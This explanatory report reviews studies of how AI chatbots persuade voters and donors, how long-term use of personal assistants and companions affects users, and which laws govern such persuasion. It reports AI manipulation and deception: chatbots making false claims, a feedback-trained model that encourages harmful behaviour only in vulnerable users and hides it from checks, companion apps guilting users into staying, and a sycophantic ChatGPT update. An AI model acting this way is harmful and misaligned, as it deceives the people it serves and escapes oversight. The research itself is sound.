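AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale after talking to a pro-Harris chatbot. Waldron's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (2026) describes larger shifts among opposition voters, of 10 points or more in many cases.

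Lin and colleagues also asked how people would vote if the election were held that day. Their comparison group had talked to the rival candidate's chatbot.

| Election | Candidate the chatbot supported | Extra share who would vote for that candidate |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Kamala Harris | 3.1 points |
| United States, 2024 | Donald Trump | 2.2 points |
| Canada, 2025 | Mark Carney | 8.4 points |
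| Canada, 2025 | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 points |
| Poland, 2025 | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 points |
| Poland, 2025 | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 points |

These gaps combine the effects of two chatbots persuading people in opposite directions, so they overstate what one could achieve alone. In the United States, for example, the share who would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 points between the start and end of a conversation with the chatbot that supported her. The smaller American effects fit the idea that voters who have already heard a lot about two candidates are hard to persuade. They are still large for a short conversation, especially since participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them.

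### Against debaters and canvassers

Up to early 2025, experiments suggested that AI persuaded people about as well as other people did. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference between AI and human persuaders was 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. But the studies used models no newer than Claude 3.7, and most comparisons involved a single message. When Hölbling and colleagues accounted for model and topic together, AI did better relative to human persuaders in conversations than in single messages. That analysis fitted five factors to only 12 results, so it may have picked up noise.

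*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* gave newer models a harder test. In three of its four experiments, people discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text with either an AI or a human, without being told which. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders competed for cash prizes, worth up to £1,000 for everyone except the randomly chosen online workers.

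| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the proposals that everyone would argue for and spent an average of eight paid hours researching them. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them, reread their old conversations and saw what it would have written in their place. They then wrote longer messages and made 54 per cent more factual claims, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

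The AI lost its lead only when the researchers made its replies slower and shorter. It normally answered in less than a second with 294 words, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. In one version of the experiment, the AI's replies averaged 55 words and arrived after about 92 seconds. The estimated difference between the AI and the coached debaters was then 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

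Slow typing may have held the human debaters back more than any lack of skill. Their pace works out to about 34 words a minute, several times slower than ordinary speech. If speed explains the AI's advantage, a canvasser might compete with it better by talking on a doorstep than by typing.

In the fourth experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising company that had worked for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave an average of 6.6 pence more, and people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more.

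### Personal data or a flood of claims

Burtell and Woodside expected a private chatbot to be more persuasive if it tailored its message to the user. Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of personalising messages. They put the person's starting opinion and reasons into the model's instructions, trained models on conversations labelled with facts such as age and party, and used the same facts to choose among possible replies. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than one point.

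Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, write that most scholars accept that personalisation makes messages more persuasive, although this depends on a disputed assumption that different groups respond differently to the same message. Their study was the only one of the seven in Hölbling and colleagues' review to use personalisation, and each of its comparisons included just 300 people. In Poland, Lin and colleagues detected no loss of votes when they removed personalisation from the chatbot's instructions.

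All these tests concern information the model had before the conversation began. A model without that information could still read what the person wrote and respond to it. A personal system may also hold months of memory, which is more than a few demographic facts.

The number of factual claims a model made was a much better guide to how much it persuaded. Hackenburg and colleagues assigned models different strategies, and an instruction to provide facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Appealing to the listener's moral values and using a method based on the sympathetic listening of door-to-door canvassers both did worse than the plain instruction. Across strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion.

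The contest with debaters gave a similar result. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at human speed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, differences in the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect any advantage from being an AI.

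The slowed AI could still read every reply, and it kept people talking for just as many turns, so the ability to respond was not enough to make it more persuasive than a good human. Listeners' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong its arguments were fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of how understood they felt fell by about seven.

This is good evidence that volume matters, but not proof, because slowing the AI changed both the length and the timing of its messages, and a listener who waits 92 seconds for a reply has time to think of objections. Volume also may not explain the whole gap between conversation and fixed text. At 0.3 points per claim, a three-point advantage would require ten extra claims, but the average conversation in Hackenburg and colleagues' study contained only 5.6 claims in total. The models in that comparison may have made more claims than average,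 but being able to answer objections could also have helped.

Chen, Kalla and Le's results are harder to reconcile with the claim-volume explanation. They used the same instruction to provide information and found no overall benefit. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0, so telling a model to use more facts doesn't reliably make it more persuasive. They also had a model rate 4,790 conversations for ten strategies. Citing sources and numbers was almost unrelated to attitude change, while urging the user to take a concrete action was the strategy most strongly related to it. The strategies weren't randomly assigned, though, and a chatbot may suggest calling a politician because the user already seems convinced.

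### The cost in accuracy

Rosenberg expected AI persuaders to cite more information than a listener could check. In the contest with debaters, 37 claims in a typical 14-minute conversation would mean about one every 23 seconds.

Many of the extra claims were wrong. Across Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 81 per cent of claims were broadly accurate, but the share fell when persuasive models were told to provide information. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The researchers also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions they had tested would produce an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. Such a system would make about 22 claims per conversation, of which nearly 30 per cent, or six or seven, would be inaccurate, compared with about one in the average conversation.

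When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but wasn't detectably more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who co-wrote both the *Science* and *Nature* papers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A model that has to make many claims may run out of accurate ones. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, despite instructions to stick to facts.

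### What training can add

Burtell and Woodside suggested that a chatbot could draft many replies and send the most persuasive one. Hackenburg and colleagues built such a system. They trained a second model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's opinion most, then used it to choose among at least 12 drafts at every turn. This increased the effect of freely available models by 2.3 points, from a baseline of 7.3, but increased the effect of leading commercial models by only 0.6 points.

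With this help, a model small enough to run on a laptop rose from about 6 to 9 points and matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Size mattered less. The researchers estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points because of training alone. Size seems to matter even less for fixed messages. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared 24 models in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025) and found the newest only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth as large.

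### From opinion to action

An operator may care more about what people do than what they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* tested whether models could get British adults to sign one of eight real petitions, on topics such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. Persuasion raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a neutral AI conversation.

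Different methods worked best for changing opinions and for getting signatures. In the second experiment, the instruction to provide information about the issue was among the best for changing opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for the best strategy, which let the model combine all the others. The claim-volume explanation therefore applies mainly to opinions.

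Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while signatures came mostly from those who already had. Lin and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the United States, where a candidate's chatbot made that candidate's supporters say they were more likely to vote. Among those not already certain to vote, the gain was about four points for Trump supporters and five for Harris supporters. The results in Canada and Poland were less consistent.

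A campaign could therefore gain from AI conversations without converting any opponents. Its supporters would also be easier to reach, since it already has their phone numbers. Businesses have a similar opportunity. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites a 2026 preprint by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro as evidence that AI can persuade people to buy things.

### How quickly the effect fades

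Several of the research teams contacted their participants again.

| Persuader and outcome | Time since the conversation | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, policy opinions (Hackenburg and colleagues) | One month | 36 to 42 per cent of the effect |
| AI, preference between Harris and Trump (Lin and colleagues) | More than a month | About a third by one method; about a quarter, not distinguishable from zero, by another |
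| AI, policy opinions (contest with human experts) | 5 to 10 months, usually about 10 | 1.9 of 12.9 points |
| Humans, policy opinions (same contest) | 5 to 10 months, usually about 10 | 0.4 of 7.3 points, not distinguishable from zero |
| AI, donations (same contest) | About 4.5 months | No detectable effect on a new donation |

Lin and colleagues tested whether the persuasion lasted using two methods, which gave different results because they answer different questions. In the main one, they checked whether people whose preference had moved during the experiment still held the new preference later. On average, about a third of the movement remained. This method makes efficient use of a small sample, but it doesn't directly show that the chatbot caused the remaining change. In the simpler one, they compared everyone who had talked to Harris's chatbot with everyone who had talked to Trump's.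 Of five outcomes, only the share planning to vote for Harris still differed clearly, by about three points.

The contest between AI and human experts had a much longer follow-up. In September 2026, 2,782 participants from the policy experiments rated the same proposals again. The AI's remaining effect was small, at 1.9 points (margin of error 0.4 to 3.3), but still 1.5 points larger than the human experts' effect. An effect that lasts for months is unlikely to come only from participants telling researchers what the researchers wanted to hear.

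The effect seems to fade quickly at first and then slowly. If an effect of 12.9 points lost 60 per cent of its strength every month, only about a thousandth of a point would remain after ten months. Far more than that remained. The one-month and ten-month figures come from different experiments, so they can't establish an exact curve, but they suggest that a small part of the change can become fairly stable.

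How much this fading matters depends on the operator's goal. A campaign that talks to voters a month before an election might keep more than a third of the effect, while one that starts the previous winter would keep little unless it talked to the same people again. Fading may not matter at all for a petition or a donation, because the person has already signed or given the money.

### What paid volunteers cannot show

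A conversation of about 14 minutes moved opinions by roughly 13 points, but 85 per cent of that movement had gone by the following September. The immediate effect is evidence against Barnes's view that brief persuasion could not do much and that the danger would come from months with a trusted companion. The later fading supports her doubts about a single encounter. It is still unclear whether repeated conversations would renew the effect or become less persuasive, which matters more for a personal system than for a campaign chatbot.

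The evidence for Rosenberg's feedback loop is weaker. Conversations do persuade more than short texts, as he would expect, but the best-supported reason for AI's lead over skilled humans is that it can write a great deal very quickly. That doesn't require a secret profile of the user, though it does require a user who is willing to read. At 294 words a reply, a typical conversation with the AI ran to about 1,900 words, more than nine times the length of the fixed message in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

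Paid volunteers may be unusually willing to engage. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants stayed for seven turns on average, though they could leave after two without losing their fee. That suggests real interest, but they had already chosen to take part in a study. They also heard from one persuader at a time, whereas a voter may hear from the other side an hour later. In the contest with human experts, the persuaders were all strangers, so the results don't show whether an AI could persuade people better than a friend or a family doctor.

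The actions in these experiments, such as signing a petition or giving away part of an unexpected pound, were also much easier than changing a vote or refusing a vaccine. A voter who answers a campaign's text at a bus stop may not read more than fifty words at a time. When the AI sent replies of that length at human speed, it was no more persuasive than a coached debater.

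## What a long relationship with one system does to its user

The AI in those experiments had about fifteen minutes to persuade people who had never talked to it before. A personal system may have months, and in a single week its user may ask it about a quarrel with her sister, a mole on her back and a loan. Even if the system served nobody else, she could come to depend on it, hear it praise her mistakes, or make a bad medical or financial decision on its advice.

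The usual account of the danger describes a feedback loop. The system remembers what a user has told it, so its answers fit her better, and she trusts it more and tells it more. The developer then trains the next version partly on signs that users were pleased or came back, such as thumbs-up clicks. That training favours whatever pleased people like her, whether or not it did them good.

### Memory, trust and disclosure

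The role of memory looks like the least supported part of this account. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version received summaries of the earlier conversations, another received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third had no information about the user. People felt closer to the chatbot with each session and found it more competent and useful, but these changes happened at about the same rate in all three groups.

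In the first session, people were less willing to take advice from the two personalised versions. The paper suggests that a machine that seems to know someone too soon may feel intrusive, but this can't fully explain the result, because the version with memory had nothing to remember on the first day. Willingness to take advice then rose in every group. Memory had a clearer effect on disclosure, since the number of personal details people revealed grew faster when the chatbot remembered earlier sessions. Everyone in the experiment talked to an AI, so some of the general rise in trust could come from answering the same questions five days in a row.

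In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) also found that memory made little difference to attachment. A warm manner mattered more, and could even be mistaken for memory. Among people whose model had no memory, the warmer versions scored 13 points higher on a 100-point scale of how personalised they seemed.

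People act on what these systems tell them. Akbulut and colleagues cite a study by Luettgau and others in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. They also cite evidence that people seldom adopt moral advice backed by poor reasons, so the trust isn't blind. This caution offers less protection against a model that can produce good-sounding reasons for bad advice.

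Some companion apps also pressure their users to stay. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of six major apps. When users said goodbye, five of the apps used tactics such as guilt, hints that the user would miss something, or descriptions of physically holding the user back. These tactics increased engagement. The evidence on spending is weaker, because the donors in the charity experiment had no prior relationship with the AI.

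### What approval teaches a model

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested the last step of the circle with simulated users. They repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In one scenario, a user tells a chatbot therapist about a strong urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. When every user rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage the harmful behavior within a few rounds, despite its earlier safety training.

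The researchers then let only 2 per cent of the users reward encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from hints that they were gullible or overdependent on the therapist. It encouraged them and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice. This behaviour earns the most approval, because a model that encouraged everybody would displease the other 98 per cent. It is also hard to detect, because a random check of 100 conversations would include about two with susceptible users, and standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no change.

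Neither remedy tested was reliable. Adding safety examples made little difference, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the data often helped, but in a travel-booking scenario, the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of the trip instead.

Later work with real people supports the worry about incentives more than the worry about targeting. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of real conversations, found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with the potential to disempower them. The ratings covered whole conversations, so they don't show that a better reply would have scored lower. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people try unlabelled flattering,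 neutral and challenging models. Nearly 55 per cent wanted to continue with the flattering one. Those who did were more likely than the other participants to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

Developers can also misjudge what users will like later if they rely on first impressions. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people at first found warm models 11 points more engaging than cold ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to four points. A company that trains on ratings of single conversations would therefore overestimate how much its users want a warm model. None of these later studies shows a model on the market singling out a vulnerable minority of users, as the simulated model did.

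### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

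OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Memory of the user sometimes made the flattery worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that it generally did.

Some expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the company had no specific test for sycophancy, and its other tests looked good. It released the update largely because the small number of users who had tried it seemed to like it. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

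The case had a similar cause to the simulation, but its pattern differed because the flattery was widespread and conspicuous. That helps explain why the company withdrew the update within days. If the model had flattered only one user in fifty, the complaints would have been fewer and easier to dismiss.

### What weeks of use do to people

Several research teams have run randomised trials to test whether regular use harms people. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared the companion app Replika with word games. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial that compared a supportive chatbot with a fellow student. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead paid regular ChatGPT users to stop using it.

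| Trial | Participants and length | What they did | Main outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults, 21 days | Replika or word games for at least 10 minutes a day | No overall effect on social health or relationships |
| UBC | 296 new students, two weeks | Texted a student, texted a chatbot or wrote one sentence in a journal each day | Loneliness fell only among those who texted a person |
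| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 UK adults, four weeks | Talked on weekdays to a model that ranged from cold to very warm | Warm models increased attachment, with no effect on emotional or social health |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 US adults, three weeks | Sought advice from a flattering, neutral or challenging model, or used none | Satisfaction with real social contact was 5.51 out of 7 with the flattering model and 5.70 with the neutral one; no difference in time spent with others |
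| Zhao and colleagues | 625 US ChatGPT users, two weeks | Gave up AI for 14 days or for one | Less loneliness and more contact with people after 14 days; no change in general wellbeing |

The average effects are small, and some studies found benefits. In experiments by Julian De Freitas, described in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, talking to an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to a person. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that loneliness fell slightly over four weeks of chatbot use. Participants also socialised slightly less, but the study had no comparison group that didn't use a chatbot, so either change could have been seasonal. A follow-up to the Replika trial found the word games more habit-forming than the companion.

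Signs of dependence are easier to find in individuals than in averages. Kirk and colleagues looked for people who grew sadder each week when the conversations ended, even as they liked the model less. About 23 per cent fitted this pattern, which is not a clinical diagnosis. They estimated that talking to a warm model rather than a cold one led one more person in every 23 to fit the pattern, or one more in every 11 if the conversations were also about emotional matters. Attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth, and the typical model released in 2025 was more than halfway to that level.

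The result from Zhao and colleagues is surprising because 84 per cent of their participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, not company. Some who gave it up asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead. The fall in loneliness was only about a tenth of a standard deviation, and participants knew which group they were in. The 14-day group could also earn $80 for staying away from AI, while the other group could earn less than $6, and fewer of the 14-day group dropped out. Still, the finding matters for persuasion because the people a user stops asking might have told her that the assistant was wrong.

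The evidence over longer periods is only observational. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, partly through less contact with people. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower wellbeing among people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions. Unhappy people may be more likely to keep using a companion, so neither result shows that the companion made them unhappy.

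### Counting people in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of crisis in a given week. About 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 per cent showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 per cent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Raicu, in *About chatbot psychosis*, notes that the company's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* multiplies the figures:

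- Psychosis or mania: 800,000,000 × 0.0007 = 560,000 people
- Suicidal planning or intent: 800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people
- Emotional attachment: also 1,200,000 people

Adding the three numbers would count some people twice, because one user can show several signs.

The first two figures count ChatGPT users in distress, whatever the cause. Any group of 800 million people includes many who are psychotic or suicidal in a given week, and some of them may turn to a chatbot because they are already ill. False alarms can also inflate the figures when a condition is rare. Suppose a condition affects one person in 10,000, and a test finds every case but wrongly flags one healthy person in 1,000. Among ten million people, it would flag 1,000 who have the condition and about 10,000 who don't. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases.

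Ordinary trials are too small to show whether using a chatbot causes psychosis or mania. At a weekly rate of 0.07 per cent, only one or two of Kirk and colleagues' 2,028 participants would show signs of either. Reliably detecting a rise of a tenth, from 0.07 to 0.077 per cent, would take about 2.4 million users in each group. No university could recruit that many, but OpenAI could do so when it tries a new model on some of its users. It could then compare how often those users and everyone else show signs of crisis, as well as how many in each group click the thumbs-up.

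OpenAI also estimated that an updated model gave 65 to 80 per cent fewer undesirable answers in such conversations. This estimate measures the model's answers and provides little evidence about what happened to the users afterwards.

### Do repeated conversations add up?

Researchers have yet to show that repeated conversations with an assistant compound its effect on what a user believes, although Barnes expected its influence to come from months of contact. Some related measures do rise. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged news with an AI's help over a month, and their rate of agreement with it rose from 20.9 to 28.5 per cent, with no clear increase after the second week. They may have agreed more simply because they learned that the AI was usually right.

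The studies conflict on other measures. Willingness to take advice grew over five days in Akbulut and colleagues' experiment, but intention to act on advice didn't grow in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial. Participants in that trial felt better understood as the weeks passed, while Kirk and colleagues' participants felt less understood.

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the right design. Its 770 Italian participants discussed one topic, such as climate change, with the same model once a week for four weeks and reported each time how far their opinion had changed. But everyone talked to a model, so there is no comparison group, and more than two-thirds of those who registered are missing from the final data. A better trial would randomly assign people to one conversation about a policy, eight conversations about it with the same system, or eight with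 a new system each time.

Simple arithmetic shows what repetition might do. Suppose one conversation moves a user by 10 points and 40 per cent of any effect survives a month, which is close to what Hackenburg and colleagues measured. If she has such a conversation every month, and each works as well as the first, the effect straight after each one is 10 points, then 14, then 15.6, and it levels off at

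10 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 16.7 points

Monthly repetition would sustain the effect but less than double it. Daily conversations leave less time for the effect to fade, so they could in principle add up to far more. But the thirtieth conversation on one subject is unlikely to work as well as the first.

### An assistant on the user's side

A personal system could also protect its user from other persuaders. The saver talking to a pension company's chatbot can't check its claims as fast as it makes them, but his own assistant could. It could also look up rival funds' fees and remind him that last year he cared more about low costs than about convenience. His trust in the assistant would help too, because he would probably take its warning more seriously than a stranger's.

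*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* provides some evidence for this kind of protection. People believed fewer false stories when an AI helped them, but they got no better at spotting falsehoods by themselves. Someone who relies on such help is well protected only while the assistant is present and honest.

The same skill can work against the user. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports four studies in which people named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked with a model randomly assigned to argue for or against it. In a typical conversation, the user wrote about 120 words, while the newest models wrote more than 2,500.

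The case for a loyal assistant therefore holds only if nobody with a conflicting interest can influence it. If the pension company pays the assistant's developer for each new customer, the assistant is also selling the pension, while the saver trusts it as a friend. Removing advertisers wouldn't be enough, because a developer funded by subscriptions still gains when people keep coming back. According to The Decoder, a leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 described "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT. An assistant trained on the saver's approval might also praise a poor choice of fund, even if nobody paid for the praise. A loyal one would have to tell him that the choice was poor, or send him to a human adviser, even if he used it less afterwards.

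## Which laws depend on audience size and which on the relationship with one person

In the United States, a human adviser hired to choose a saver's pension fund has a legal duty to act in the saver's interest, but a newspaper columnist who recommends the same fund to a million readers does not owe them that duty. Some rules on AI also apply because a system forms a relationship with one person or is likely to harm one, while others apply once a service has a large enough audience.

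### The distinction before AI

In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the US Supreme Court distinguished personal investment advice from advice published for a general readership. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, had revoked Christopher Lowe's registration as an investment adviser after convictions that included one for misappropriating a client's money. He kept selling newsletters about stocks, and the Court let him continue because the law on investment advisers exempts genuine publications of general and regular circulation. The Court read the law as aimed at personal relationships, in which a client relies on advice fitted to his own circumstances, and saw more danger of fraud and overreaching in those relationships than in publications sold on the open market. The size of Lowe's readership didn't matter, because every subscriber got the same newsletter.

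An AI assistant's developer sells one product to the public, as a publisher does, but the assistant's answer to a saver about his own pension is closer to what an adviser provides.

The outcomes of two cases about lawyers looking for clients depended on the method of persuasion. In *Ohralik v. Ohio State Bar Association* (1978), a lawyer approached two 18-year-old women after a car crash, one of them while she lay in traction in hospital, and got both to hire him. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld his punishment. Someone who faces a trained persuader in person feels pressure to answer at once and has no time to compare offers. Usually nobody else is present, so misconduct is hard to prove. For those reasons, a state may ban the practice without proving harm in each case.

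In *Shapero v. Kentucky Bar Association* (1988), a lawyer wanted to write to homeowners facing foreclosure, who might be as desperate as someone a lawyer approaches in hospital. The Court held that Kentucky couldn't ban all such letters, because a homeowner can ignore a letter or throw it away, and the state can require lawyers to file copies. The recipients' vulnerability wasn't enough to justify a ban, so the Court considered whether the method of contact made it easy to exploit them.

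A text conversation with an AI is like the letter in some ways, since the user can put the phone down and keeps a copy. The American Bar Association's model rules for lawyers treat text messages and chat rooms like letters because people can easily disregard them. But a chatbot answers each objection within seconds, as the lawyer at the bedside could. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments tended to keep talking long after they could have left, so being free to leave may protect people less than the model rules imply.

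The lawyers in *Ohralik* and *Shapero* wanted paying clients, and US courts protect commercial speech less than political speech. The same day it decided *Ohralik*, the Supreme Court sided with another lawyer in *In re Primus*. She had written to a woman offering free help from the American Civil Liberties Union, which brings cases to advance civil rights. Because her letter was political expression, the state could not punish her without evidence of actual wrongdoing or harm. A political campaign using a chatbot would have a better claim to this protection than a company using one to sell pensions.

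### What triggers the current rules

| Rule | What triggers it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, strictest tier | 45 million average monthly users in the EU | Extra duties for ChatGPT begin in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Training compute, or a decision that can take user numbers into account | In force since August 2025 |
| EU political advertising regulation | A political message, normally paid for or part of a campaign | In force since October 2025 |
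| US limits on AI voice calls | An artificial voice, even in a single call | In force; regulator's ruling dates from February 2024 |
| EU AI Act, ban on harmful manipulation | Likely significant harm to a person or group | In force since February 2025 |
| EU AI Act, notice that a system is AI | Direct interaction with a person | In force since August 2026 |
| California SB 243 | A chatbot able to sustain a relationship | In force since January 2026 |
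| California SB 1119 | The same kind of chatbot, mainly when children can use it | Signed; most duties begin in July 2027 |
| New York's 2025 companion law | An AI companion, whatever the user's age | In force since November 2025 |
| New York S9051B | An AI companion used by a minor | Signed; begins in January 2027 |
| China's measures on human-like services | Ongoing emotional interaction, with an extra assessment at 100,000 monthly users | In force since July 2026 |

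### Rules tied to reach

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, places extra duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, ChatGPT became a "very large online search engine" under the DSA on 31 August 2026. OpenAI must now assess and reduce the risks that ChatGPT poses, including risks to elections, children and users' mental well-being.

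*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million users in the EU. Designation under the Digital Services Act (DSA) brings independent audits, data access for approved researchers and a public archive of advertisements. The archive matters because OpenAI had announced weeks earlier that it would sell advertising in ChatGPT across Europe.

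It's unsettled whether these duties cover chats in which ChatGPT doesn't search the web. The Commission had earlier designated Snapchat for its social network but not for its private messages. Vermeulen and Lemoine think OpenAI may have to assess the chat function anyway, as a system related to search. If they are wrong, a voter asking about two candidates would be using a supervised service when ChatGPT searches the web, but might not be when it answers without searching.

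A threshold based on audience size suits the risk from an AI that advises many voters, because its political lean doesn't cancel out across the electorate. Such a threshold does little about an operator with a small audience. The chatbot that texted voters in Wisconsin had about 10,000 conversations, so its audience would have to be about 4,500 times as large to meet the DSA's threshold.

The EU AI Act uses audience size less directly. It places extra duties on general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", including tests for dangerous behaviour and reports of serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to qualify if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, based partly on its number of registered end users and whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. These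 duties fall on the model's developer, not on a campaign that uses it. They also might not cover a small model trained for persuasion, like the one in Hackenburg and colleagues' study that can run on a laptop.

The EU's regulation on political advertising applies to messages that political actors pay for or spread as part of a campaign, whatever the size of the audience. Each advertisement must carry a label naming its sponsor, the election it concerns and any use of targeting, along with a notice with further details such as the amount paid. The companies involved must keep records for seven years. They may use personal data to target online advertisements only with the person's explicit consent, and can't build profiles from sensitive data such as religion or political opinions. Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU when the regulation took effect, so campaigns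 there have more reason to try direct conversation.

Under US federal election law, a campaign's mailings or telephone calls become a form of public communication, which normally has to name its sponsor, when more than 500 identical or "substantially similar" ones go out within 30 days. Messages that differ only in the recipient's name or town still count toward the 500. A chatbot can change the argument itself for every voter, which the rule's drafters had no reason to expect.

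The US limits on AI voice calls began with a concern about the number of calls, but they apply to each call. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled the next month that a 1991 law on "artificial or prerecorded" voices covers AI-generated ones. A campaign therefore generally needs consent before using an AI voice to call someone's mobile phone. The ruling is now less secure because the Supreme Court decided in June 2025 that trial courts needn't follow the FCC's reading of the law.

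The same 1991 law restricts text messages mainly when the sender uses an automatic dialling system. In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court limited that term to equipment that generates numbers randomly or in sequence, whereas campaigns usually take numbers from voter lists. A campaign may therefore need a voter's consent to have an AI model call them, but not to have it text them the same words.

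### Rules tied to the individual

The AI Act's ban on manipulation has no minimum number of users. It applies when four conditions hold:

1. An AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The techniques aim to distort a person's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision.
3. The person makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
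4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The harm can be to the person, someone else or a group. A separate clause bans exploiting someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation. The largest fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

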